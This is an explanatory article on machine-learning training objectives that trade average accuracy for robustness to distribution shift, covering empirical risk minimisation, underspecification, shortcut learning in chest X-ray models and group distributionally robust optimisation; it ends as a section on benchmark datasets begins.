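# Training objectives that balance accuracy with robustness to distribution shift

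## What a training objective measures and what it leaves out

A training objective is the quantity that a training procedure tries to minimize or maximize as it adjusts a model's parameters. For most models, that quantity is the average error over a large set of examples. A model trained this way may be right very often on data like its training data and still fail on a small group of patients, on a slightly blurred photograph, or in a hospital that contributed no training data. Researchers have proposed other objectives that aim for steadier performance in such cases, often with some loss of average accuracy.

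### Loss, accuracy and empirical risk minimisation

A classifier takes an input *x*, such as a photograph, and returns a probability for each possible label *y*, such as "cat" or "dog". Accuracy is the share of inputs for which the most probable label is correct. A loss function scores how bad each prediction is. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. It is about 0.01 when that probability is 0.99, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01.

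Training minimizes a loss instead of maximizing accuracy directly because accuracy has no useful gradient. Most small changes to the parameters change the loss slightly but don't change any of the model's answers, so accuracy stays the same.

Write *h* for the model, ℓ for the loss and *n* for the number of training examples. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) picks, from the set *H* of models that the developer's chosen design can express, the one with the lowest average loss:

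$$\hat h_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{h \in H} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(h(x_i), y_i)$$

The average on the right is the empirical risk, which stands in for the true risk, the expected loss over the whole population behind the data. Nobody can compute the true risk because nobody has data on the whole population. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) explains that if the examples are independent draws from that population, the two risks converge as *n* grows, and minimising the empirical risk comes close to minimising the true risk. Every example has the same weight, 1/*n*, so a group that supplies 5% of the examples has 5% of the weight, however much a mistake harms its members.

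A low value of the objective is only a means to a good model. *Optimization and Deep Learning*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, treats the goal of optimisation, minimising a function, as different in kind from the developer's goal of finding a suitable model with finite data. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why ERM can disappoint. A small sample may miss regions of the input space, which then get no weight; labels may be wrong; and the population the model is used on may differ from the one behind the training set.

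Developers use a held-out test set to detect overfitting, but it won't reveal a distribution shift if it comes from the same source as the training data. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes a case from its authors' experience, in which a start-up wanted to develop a blood test for a disease of older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company used samples from university students for comparison. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet, and it would have scored just as well on held-out samples from the same sources. Those differences would not help it distinguish real patients from healthy men of the same age.

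### Three numbers that people call performance

Training a model involves three numbers that people often treat as one. The first is the loss, which training minimises. The second is the metric the developer uses to choose which model to keep, usually from several saved versions (checkpoints) of one training run. This metric is measured on a separate set of validation data. The third is the metric the developer reports on the test data.

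Cross-entropy loss and accuracy can disagree even when all the data come from one distribution. According to *Don't stop me now* (2026), a study of how developers choose checkpoints, selecting by cross-entropy can miss the checkpoint with the highest accuracy. Suppose two checkpoints are evaluated on ten validation examples with two possible labels. The first gives the right label a probability of 0.99 on nine examples and 0.001 on the other. Its accuracy is 90% and its average loss is 0.70, nearly all of it from the single confident mistake. The second gives the right label a probability of 0.7 on seven examples and 0.45 on three, so its accuracy is only 70%, but its average loss is 0.49. A developer who selects by loss would keep the second checkpoint even though it is less accurate.

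The reported metric can differ even more from the training objective. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of ten datasets for testing models on realistic changes in the data, includes photographs from wildlife cameras. It scores that task by macro F1, an average over species that gives rare animals the same weight as common ones, because ecologists most need to track rare and endangered animals. Neither training on average loss nor selecting a model by average accuracy optimizes for that score. *Dive into Deep Learning* calls accuracy "seldom the right measure" when predictions are used to make decisions, because some errors do much more harm than others.

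### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. If *p*(*x*, *y*) is the probability of an input *x* and its label *y* occurring together, then distribution shift means *p*<sub>train</sub>(*x*, *y*) ≠ *p*<sub>test</sub>(*x*, *y*). Data from the training distribution are in-distribution (ID), and data from any other distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD).

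The joint probability *p*(*x*, *y*) can be factored as *p*(*x*)*p*(*y*|*x*) or *p*(*y*)*p*(*x*|*y*), and *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) classifies shifts by which factor changes. In the table below, the night-time camera example comes from *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), the disease and soft drink examples come from *Dive into Deep Learning*, and the comment filter example is based on one of the *WILDS* datasets.

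| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of inputs, *p*(*x*) | The right label for a given input, *p*(*y*\|*x*) | A vision model that learned from daytime images runs at night |
| Label shift | How common each label is, *p*(*y*) | What inputs with that label look like, *p*(*x*\|*y*) | A disease becomes more common, with the same symptoms |
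| Concept shift | The right label for a given input, *p*(*y*\|*x*) | The mix of inputs, in the pure case | The same soft drink goes by different names across the United States |
| Subpopulation shift | The proportions of the groups in the mix | The data within each group | A filter for abusive comments meets more posts about a minority than its training data held |

Tamang and colleagues use "concept shift" mainly for categories that were missing from training, such as a fox shown to a classifier trained only on cats and dogs, but this reference uses the term as defined in the table. In the table's sense, concept shift occurs in language models whenever a fact goes out of date. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, gives the example of asking which team Lionel Messi plays for. A model trained before 2023 may still answer Paris Saint-Germain, although the correct answer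 has become Inter Miami.

Subpopulation shift has a convenient formula. *WILDS* treats the data as a mixture of domains, such as hospitals, regions or demographic groups, where domain *d* has its own fixed distribution *P<sub>d</sub>*:

$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d, \qquad P^{\text{test}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{test}} P_d$$

Training and use differ only in the domain weights *q*. If a domain has zero weight in training but a positive weight in use, the model faces a new environment, which *WILDS* treats as a separate problem called domain generalisation. *Change is Hard* (2023) further divides subpopulation shift into cases where some labels are scarce in training, where some input attributes are scarce or absent in training, and where an attribute is correlated with a label in training but not in use (a spurious correlation).

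No training method can cope with every shift. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives an extreme case in which the distribution of inputs stays the same but all the labels flip, so every cat is now labelled "dog" and every dog "cat". Unlabelled inputs would not reveal the change. Any claim that a model is robust therefore rests on an assumption about what will stay fixed.

### The distribution edge

The inputs that matter most here are at the distribution edge, which means they are rare in the training distribution or lie just outside it. There are four kinds, and each has led to its own family of objectives.

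Rare subgroups are the simplest case, since each is a named part of the population with few examples in the data. High-loss examples are individual inputs that the model handles badly, with no label identifying what they have in common. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes shifts that can be traced to particular subpopulations from shifts that cannot. Altered inputs are ordinary inputs after a limited change, either accidental, such as blur or sensor noise, or intended to cause an error. New environments are entire settings missing from the training data, such as another hospital that stains tissue slides differently.

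The distinction between rare and new domains is not always sharp. As *WILDS* notes, a domain may appear in the training set at a very low frequency, and whether to call it rare or new is then mostly a matter of convenience.

### Two models with almost the same average

Suppose that 95% of cases in a population are common and 5% are rare, and that a developer has to choose between two models.

| | Common cases | Rare cases | Average, 95/5 mix | Average, 50/50 mix |
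|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 99% | 20% | 95.05% | 59.5% |
| Model B | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

A's average accuracy is 0.05 percentage points higher than B's. Out of 10,000 test cases, A gets 9,505 right and B gets 9,500, but chance alone would typically move either count by about 22. However, 400 of A's 495 mistakes are on the 500 rare cases, compared with only 25 of B's 500 mistakes.

If rare cases become half of the population, A's average drops to 59.5% and B's stays the same. A's average starts at 99% with no rare cases and falls by 0.79 points for each percentage point of rare cases. A therefore leads only while rare cases make up less than about 5.06% of the population, which is just above their share in the original mix.

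However, B errs five times as often as A on common cases, and in a population with no rare cases it would be the worse model by four points. The choice between them depends on which cases the developer expects the model to encounter and how bad a failure on a rare case would be, and the average over the training distribution doesn't provide either piece of information.

### The general form of a robust objective

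A developer who knew about the 50/50 mix in advance could correct for it within ERM by giving rare cases a weight of 10 (their 50% share in use divided by their 5% share in training) and common cases a weight of about 0.53. The same method works for covariate shift, where each example gets the weight *p*<sub>test</sub>(*x*)/*p*<sub>train</sub>(*x*), and *Dive into Deep Learning* shows how to estimate that ratio from unlabelled inputs. But estimating the ratio requires a sample from the population of use, and the weighting fails for inputs that could not have appeared in training, because their weight would be infinite.

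Often the developer has no such sample. The alternative is to name a whole set of distributions that might arise and to train with all of them in view. Hanselle and colleagues bring a large family of methods under one formula of this kind, with three choices in it:

$$\hat h = \arg\min_{h \in H} \; \underset{Q \,\in\, \mathcal U(P_{\text{ref}})}{\Phi} \; \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(h(x),y)\big], \qquad \mathcal U(P_{\text{ref}}) = \{Q : \Delta(Q, P_{\text{ref}}) \le \varrho\}$$

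*P*<sub>ref</sub> is the reference distribution, normally the training data or a smoothed version of them. 𝒰 is the ambiguity set, which contains every distribution *Q* within a distance ϱ of the reference, as measured by Δ. Φ is the rule for combining the expected losses over that set into one number. It can take the worst of them, an average, or the best. Taking the worst gives distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). Taking the best is useful when the developer believes that the training data contain corrupted examples which a good model ought to ignore. With the training data as reference and ϱ = 0, the set contains only the reference distribution and the formula reduces to ERM.

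For the two models above, suppose the reference is the 95/5 mix and the share of rare cases can range from zero to one half. B scores 95% under every rule, while A scores 59.5% under the worst-case rule, 79.25% under an even average over the range, and 99% under the best-case rule, the only one of the three that favors A. The choice of distance also affects which inputs *Q* can include. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, *Q* can only reweight what the reference already contains. With the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move, *Q* can also include inputs that nobody collected.

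Most robustness terms are special cases of this formula. A group term lets *Q* change the proportions of predefined groups, and in its strictest form (group DRO) the worst case is the highest average loss of any group. A tail term lets *Q* move weight between individual examples up to a cap. With conditional value at risk, one of the choices Liu and colleagues list, the worst case is the average loss over the highest-loss fraction of the data. A perturbation term lets *Q* shift each input a limited distance, and training against the worst such shifts is adversarial training.

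There are also settings in between. If group *g* has reference weight *p<sub>g</sub>* and average loss ℓ<sub>*g*</sub>, Hanselle and colleagues show that the quantity

$$A_\tau = \tau \log \sum_g p_g \, e^{\ell_g/\tau}$$

approaches the ordinary average as τ grows large and the loss of the worst group as τ shrinks to zero. With error rates as the losses and the 95/5 weights, B scores 0.05 at every τ, because its two groups fare alike. A scores 0.0495 when τ is very large, about 0.07 at τ = 1 and about 0.50 at τ = 0.1, on its way to 0.80. A very mild tilt towards the worse-off group is enough to reverse the order of the two models.

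Invariance penalties work differently. They name no set of distributions. The developer keeps the average loss and adds a second term to it,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(h(x_i), y_i) + \lambda\, \Omega(h),$$

where Ω grows when the relationship that the model relies on differs from one training environment to another, and λ sets how much that counts. The penalty needs training data from at least two environments, with a record of which example came from which.

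## How optimising average accuracy produces brittle models

A model can fit its training distribution very well and still be brittle, meaning that its accuracy collapses after a change that would hardly trouble a person, such as a different background or a new make of camera. Sometimes this happens because a spurious correlation improves prediction on in-distribution data, so the model with the best in-distribution score has to use it. In other cases a sound model would score just as well as a brittle one, and nothing in the training procedure favours the sound one. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call the first problem structural failure and the second underspecification. They argue that structural failure, the usual explanation, accounts for only some of this brittleness.

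### Spurious features that improve prediction

Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, retell a standard example in which a developer trains a classifier to tell cows from camels. Most photographs show cows on pasture and camels in the desert, so the background predicts the label, and the classifier tends to call a cow on sand a camel.

Bayes' rule gives the weight that the background deserves in the best ID prediction. Suppose that cows and camels are equally common and that the background agrees with the label in 95% of photographs. Suppose also that, within each species, the animal's appearance *a* is independent of the background *b*. The log-odds of "cow", meaning the logarithm of the probability of a cow divided by the probability of a camel, is then a sum of two terms:

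$$\ln\frac{P(\text{cow}\mid a,b)}{P(\text{camel}\mid a,b)} = \ln\frac{P(a\mid \text{cow})}{P(a\mid \text{camel})} + \ln\frac{P(b\mid \text{cow})}{P(b\mid \text{camel})}$$

A grass background adds ln(0.95/0.05), about 2.9, to the log-odds that the animal is a cow, and a sand background subtracts the same amount. To outweigh a misleading background, the animal's appearance must shift the log-odds by more than 2.9 in the other direction. A viewer who saw only the animal would have to be more than 95% sure what it was.

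If the animal's appearance is a weak cue, right 85% of the time because many of the animals are small or blurred, it contributes ln(0.85/0.15), or about 1.7, to the log-odds. The background contributes about 2.9, so the best in-distribution model follows the background whenever the two cues conflict. That model is right on 95% of in-distribution photographs, while a model that uses only the animal's appearance is right on 85%. In a region where the background matches the label only 5% of the time, grass should contribute −2.9, but the first model still adds +2.9. Its accuracy falls to 5%, while the animal-only model stays at 85%.

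Training still favours using the background when appearance is a more reliable cue. If appearance is right 98% of the time, it contributes 3.9 to the log-odds and outweighs the background whenever the two disagree, so the model is 98% accurate with or without the background. But training minimises the loss, and using the background as well halves the average cross-entropy, from 0.098 to 0.048. After the reversal, the answers are still 98% correct, but the loss rises to 0.44, mostly because the cues now conflict on nearly every photograph and the model gives the right answer a probability of only 0.72.

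More data from the same source would not fix any of these structural failures, though it can reduce ordinary overfitting. The true *p*(*y*|*x*) of the training population depends on the background, so a larger sample only lets the model estimate that dependence more precisely.

In statistics, a spurious correlation is one without a causal link between the two variables. Bell and Wang show why that definition fits prediction poorly. The phase of the moon drives both the tides and the brightness of the night, so night-time brightness reliably predicts the tidal range without causing it. They reviewed the machine-learning literature and found very few papers that relied on a causal definition. Researchers instead objected to correlations that were irrelevant to the task, failed on new data, differed from what a person would use, or did social harm. Of these criteria, failure on new data is the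 one that matters for distribution shift.

Surgical ink in photographs of skin is a real counterpart of the grass. Dermatologists often mark a suspicious lesion with a pen before they photograph or remove it. D'Amour and colleagues cite work by Winkler and colleagues (2019) on a neural network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on these marks. A doctor's decision to mark a lesion may draw on information that is not in the image, such as the patient's history, so the ink can add evidence that the lesion's appearance does not, and the best ID model has to use it. In practice, though, the classifier would help to make the diagnosis, often before anyone had marked the lesion. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* reports that a model built to separate moles from melanomas rated several benign moles as more serious when they had pen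 marks beside them, and that its specificity, the share of benign lesions it correctly cleared, dropped significantly.

Machine-learning researchers call this kind of reliance shortcut learning, or the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals. Models also learn shortcuts where the best ID model wouldn't need them. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026), deep networks tend to fit whichever predictive feature is simplest, such as a background texture or a watermark, and may ignore a more complex feature that is relevant to the task. If a watermark and the shape of a horse were each enough to identify every horse in a data set, average loss would give the developer no reason to expect the model to use the shape.

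### Models that tie on the training distribution

A training procedure is underspecified when it could return many models with about the same ID performance. Bell and Wang note that infinitely many functions fit a fixed training set perfectly, and that a developer has only limited control over which one the optimiser finds. This is a problem when the models behave differently on other data, as they often do. The two models in the earlier example did, although their averages differed by less than chance could explain.

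D'Amour and colleagues first show the problem in an epidemic model with only two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days *D* that a patient remains infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infections grows at the rate β − 1/*D*. Early case counts are enough to estimate that difference, but not β or *D* separately. A transmission rate of 1.2 per day with one infectious day gives a growth rate of 0.2, and so does a transmission rate of 0.21 with 100 infectious days. Both versions fit the early counts equally well, but about 1.5% of the population is infected at the peak in the first and about 81% in the second. The forecast depended on the arbitrary value of *D* from which the fitting began, even though D'Amour and colleagues had generated the data from the model itself, so its equations were exactly right.

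D'Amour and colleagues used real genetic data to build 1,000 polygenic risk scores, each predicting pressure inside the eye from many genetic variants. Neighbouring variants are often so closely correlated that a researcher can keep one from each cluster and drop the rest, and each score used a different selection. All the scores did about equally well on the mostly British population that supplied the training data, but their performance varied far more on people from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.135, so choosing the best score on British data was almost no help in finding one that transferred.

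Neural networks usually have more parameters than training examples, so it is hard to avoid having different models with the same average accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues show mathematically that, for a simple network with random first-layer weights, two independent draws of those weights give models with indistinguishable in-distribution error. For each model, some small shift in the inputs roughly triples its error but hardly affects the other model's.

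### Identical training runs with different seeds

For large networks, nobody can write down the full set of tied models, so D'Amour and colleagues sampled from it. They trained the same design on the same data several times, changing only a minor detail, usually the random seed, which fixes arbitrary choices such as the parameters' starting values. After checking that the resulting models had nearly equal ID scores, they ran stress tests, each designed to probe a specific behaviour that ID accuracy does not reveal.

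In image recognition, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of Big Transfer (BiT), a larger network already trained on JFT-300M, a collection of some 300 million images. The stress tests were ImageNet-C, which applies artificial corruptions to the ImageNet test images, and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets and the corruptions at their highest intensity.

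| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, unaltered | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on unaltered ones. If their scores followed a normal distribution, the best and worst of the 50 copies would be about 11 points apart on pixelated images and half a point apart on ImageNet. Accuracy on ImageNet had no clear correlation with accuracy on the corrupted images, so a developer could not have used ImageNet scores to pick the better copies.

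The spread on ObjectNet was much smaller, but the copies disagreed more than their averages suggest. Two ResNet-50 copies gave different answers on 16% of ImageNet images and 51% of ObjectNet images. For BiT, the figures were 6% and 25%.

In an experiment closer to medical use, D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a network that detects diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes, and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. They measured the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a model scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The ten AUCs varied more on the new camera than on the standard test set, and the smaller number of new-camera images, 287 against 3,712, did not explain the difference (*z* = 2.47,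 one-sided *p* = 0.007). The copies also differed in calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Two of them had almost the same calibration on all four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one.

The researchers ran a similar test on a classifier of skin conditions, comparing its accuracy across skin types. This evidence is weaker, because only one of the four skin types they examined showed more variation than sampling noise would readily explain (*p* = 0.03), and they describe the analysis as exploratory.

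The researchers trained BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters, five times from scratch and fine-tuned each version 20 times per task. On one task, deciding which person in a sentence a pronoun refers to, accuracy across the 100 models ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%. The stress test used sentences whose wording settles the answer, and measured how much each model relied on the link between gender and profession instead. The correlation between that reliance and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. On a second task, judging how similar two sentences are, the correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. More accurate models were hardly more likely to use the stereotype, so good performance did not require it.

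D'Amour and colleagues found a comparable result with health records. They trained 15 versions of a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, using data from 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The versions differed in their random seed and in the type of recurrent unit, a building block of the network. They scored between 34.6 and 36.6 out of 100 on a standard measure of detection. The researchers then shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests with no direct bearing on the diagnosis, both of which reflect hospital routine more than the patient's body. Performance fell and varied more between versions. Two versions that differed only in their seed each changed many decisions about who was at risk, but mostly for different patients or at different times.

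### What the spread between models reveals

D'Amour and colleagues treat variation between models as the mark of underspecification, because a large spread between identical training runs means that an arbitrary choice, rather than the training data and the objective, determined the relevant behaviour. If a conflict between ID accuracy and sound behaviour were the only cause, every run should produce a model that relies on the background, or the ink, to improve its predictions, and all the models should lose about the same amount of accuracy when the correlation breaks.

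Small test sets can also cause a spread in scores between copies of a model, so the researchers tested for sampling noise. Even when underspecification contributes to a failure, it may not account for most of it. The average ResNet-50 copy lost 56 points on pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points between copies. Changing the seed therefore explained only a small part of the loss, and even the best copy did very badly.

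However, a drop that all the copies share does not prove that the best ID model had to be brittle. Heavy pixelation destroys information that any model would need. The copies might also all learn the same easy shortcut because they share a network design and an optimiser, even though a sound model with an equal ID score exists. D'Amour and colleagues say that changing the seed explores only a small part of the set of models with equal ID scores, and they expect that varying other routine choices, such as the learning rate or the initialisation method, would uncover more.

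The distinction affects how much ID accuracy a developer should expect to lose by making a model robust. In the version of the cow example with the weak cue, making the classifier ignore the background lowers ID accuracy by ten points, and no method can recover them without better information about the animal. If sound and brittle models have equal ID accuracy, a constraint that selects a sound one need not lower it. In a preliminary experiment, D'Amour and colleagues removed the time of day from the kidney model's inputs and got the same ID performance. Averaging the predictions of many equally accurate models is a common way to raise ID accuracy, but it can't replace such a constraint because some of the models may rely on the shortcut.

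### High scores that hid a fault

Several of the clearest cases come from chest X-rays, partly because researchers assembled large public collections of them from hospital archives. These archives record how hospitals treat their patients as well as what is wrong with them.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network that detects pneumothorax, in which air escapes into the space around the lung. The network's AUC was 0.87, in line with a published result. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. He then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set by whether a drain was visible. The network's AUC was 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without. Its positive predictions were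 correct 90% of the time in the group with drains and 60% in the group without.

Drains were present in 80% of the pneumothorax cases, so the overall score mostly reflected performance on treated patients, who had the least to gain from detection. Untreated pneumothorax can kill, and a model in an emergency department would mostly be used on patients who have not been treated yet. A test at another hospital might well have missed the fault, because hospitals everywhere treat the condition with drains.

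Average accuracy can also hide poor performance on a subgroup even when the model uses no shortcut. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a hip-fracture detector with an AUC of 0.994 that found 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of subtle ones. The subtle fractures had faint visible signs and made up only 38 of the 643 fractures in the test set.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), the shortcut was the hospital where the X-ray was taken. The researchers trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% of images were labelled as pneumonia, and from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, where 1.2% were. The log-odds of pneumonia were therefore about 3.8 higher for an image from Mount Sinai than for one from the NIH, compared with a gap of about 5.9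 between grass and sand in the cow example. The network had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on images from a patient network in Indiana.

Zech and colleagues also tested a trivial rule that ignored the image and ranked patients only by their hospital's rate of pneumonia. It scored 0.861 on the combined test set. Within a single hospital, where that rate cannot distinguish between patients, the network scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Its score of 0.815 in Indiana was no worse than these. Networks trained at only one of the two hospitals scored lower in Indiana, at 0.725 and 0.756. The score of 0.931 had overstated the network's skill at reading X-rays from the start, which became apparent when the network was tested in Indiana.

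The researchers then tested whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible. They drew groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, keeping the overall pneumonia rate the same but varying the rate at each hospital. When the two hospitals had equal rates, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from the same hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 at the same hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Only 39 of the 3,807 Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the estimates there are imprecise and the fall is much less certain than the rise.

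A separate network could identify an X-ray's source almost without error, correctly classifying 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in a corner of the image to mark left or right, but most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the source. Using images from only one hospital would not have solved the problem, because a network also perfectly separated Mount Sinai's emergency-department images from its ward images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and their patients had different rates of pneumonia.

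Early systems for detecting COVID-19 in X-rays could use an even stronger shortcut. Many developers took positive images from one collection and negative images from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the label perfectly. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) recreated this set-up with 408 positive images, mostly from scientific publications and websites, and more than 112,000 negative images from the NIH. The networks performed very well on held-out images from the same sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain.

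To find out what the networks were using, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative image. The predicted log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 in the negative image, multiplying the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 in the positive one. When they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size as a control, only four had a larger effect than the marker in the negative image, and none did in the positive one. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of another negative image also raised the predicted odds, because patients in the two collections tended to be positioned differently in the frame.

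The researchers considered other explanations for the loss. Simpler networks did no better. The collections also defined a positive case differently, which could matter because some patients with a positive laboratory test have no visible signs on an X-ray. But the loss remained when the researchers counted as positive only images in which a radiologist had noted signs of the disease. Training on the Spanish images, whose positive and negative cases came from the same region, produced a similar loss in the other direction.

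DeGrave and colleagues also warn against treating a test at a new hospital as proof that a network is sound. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both collections. If either correlates with COVID-19 at both places, a network can use it and still pass the test. They conclude that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance. The marker experiment supports the claim that shortcuts mattered a great deal, but it can't show exactly how much of the performance came from them.

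### Pretrained models and a recent test

Pretraining on a large general dataset has not removed the effect in the models tested this way. The pneumonia networks and the main COVID-19 network had trained on ImageNet before training on X-rays. BiT, which had far more pretraining than ResNet-50, was much more accurate on every stress test in the table, yet its copies still varied about twenty times as much on images with altered contrast as on ordinary images. With BERT, the pretraining seed still affected the models after fine-tuning, and some pretrained versions consistently produced models that relied more on gender stereotypes. Pretraining can therefore build in a weakness before the developer of a particular application starts work.

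BiT and BERT are old models, and their results can't establish how much the choice of seed matters in today's far larger models. Repeating the experiment at that scale would mean training a very expensive model several times. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that underspecification might account for a larger share of the remaining errors as models grow, but they did not test this.

Shortcuts were still easy to produce in image classifiers in 2026. Delzer and Bender compared ways of correcting them on synthetic and real images. Their conditions were meant to resemble medical work, with little data and a very strong correlation between the label and an irrelevant feature. Earlier evaluations had often used validation data with many exceptions to the correlation. Delzer and Bender kept the correlation in the validation data, as a developer who hadn't noticed it would, and found that this left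 too few exceptions to choose reliably between models or settings. For example, if an irrelevant feature matches the label in 98% of 500 validation images, a model that uses only that feature scores 98%. Only ten images can reveal the fault, and each one changes the accuracy on that group by ten percentage points.

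## Training for the worst-performing group

A developer who can name the groups on which a model is likely to fail can include them in the training objective. The groups could be patients with and without a chest drain for the pneumothorax detector, or the four combinations of animal and background for the cow classifier. Group DRO, the strictest form of the group term, minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues developed an efficient way to train large networks on this objective in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They also found that it often achieves very little unless the developer stops the network from fitting its training data perfectly.

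### The objective

Suppose the training data contain *m* groups, with *n<sub>g</sub>* examples in group *g*. Write *L<sub>g</sub>*(*h*) for the average loss of model *h* on the training examples of that group. Group DRO picks

$$\hat h_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_{h \in H} \; \max_{g \in \{1,\dots,m\}} L_g(h), \qquad L_g(h) = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\, g_i = g} \ell(h(x_i), y_i)$$

The ambiguity set behind this formula contains every mixture of the groups, with non-negative weights *q<sub>g</sub>* that sum to one. The formula needs to include only single groups because the expected loss on a mixture, the sum of *q<sub>g</sub>L<sub>g</sub>*, is a weighted average of the group losses and so cannot exceed the largest of them. For example, if a common group has a loss of 0.1 and a rare group has a loss of 1.6, an even mixture has a loss of 0.85, and the loss rises to 1.6 as the rare group's weight increases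 to one. If two groups tie for the largest loss, every mixture of those two has that same loss.

The worst-group loss doesn't depend on group size, so a group of 56 images can determine it as easily as a group of 3,500. Improving any group other than the worst leaves it unchanged, so models with group losses of (0.5, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.5) score the same, although most developers would prefer the second.

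Sagawa and colleagues chose groups over a more general set of distributions, such as all those within some distance of the training data, because a general set can include implausible distributions and make the model too pessimistic. In their experiments, each group is a combination of a label and an attribute spuriously correlated with it. Training requires a group label for every example, but the model never receives the group label as an input, so it can make predictions on data without group labels.

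### The algorithm

The group with the highest average loss can change abruptly as the model changes. An earlier algorithm trained only on that group at each step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their own algorithm keeps a weight *q<sub>g</sub>* for each group and shifts the weights gradually. In its simplest form, one step runs as follows.

1. Draw a group *g* at random, each with equal probability, and then draw an example (*x*, *y*) from that group.
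2. Compute the loss ℓ on the example, multiply *q<sub>g</sub>* by exp(*η<sub>q</sub>*ℓ), and divide all the weights by their sum so that they add up to one again.
3. Update the model's parameters *θ* by a gradient step scaled by the group's weight: *θ* ← *θ* − *η<sub>θ</sub> q<sub>g</sub>* ∇ℓ.

The constants *η<sub>q</sub>* and *η<sub>θ</sub>* set how fast the weights and the parameters change, respectively. For the two groups with losses of 0.1 and 1.6, if both weights start at 0.5, *η<sub>q</sub>* is 0.1, and the losses stay fixed, the rare group's weight rises to 0.54 after one draw from each group and to 0.82 after ten from each. In practice the losses change, because the rare group now has more influence on the parameters. If its loss falls below that of the common group, the weights start to move back.

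Sagawa and colleagues process examples in small batches, and the extra bookkeeping changes the running time by less than 5%. They prove that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T* over *T* steps, but the proof requires the loss to be a convex function of the parameters (bowl-shaped, without separate valleys), and neural network losses are not convex.

Feoktistov, Ignashin and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs*, point out this gap between proof and practice and also criticise the plain gradient step for the parameters. They replace it with a step like that of Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size to each parameter, and prove convergence without assuming convexity. They also penalise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the weights *q* and reference weights *p*, so that the weights don't collapse onto a single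 group. For average group losses, the worst case under such a penalty equals *A<sub>τ</sub>* from the first section, where τ is the strength of the penalty.

### Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three problems that later researchers have used many times.

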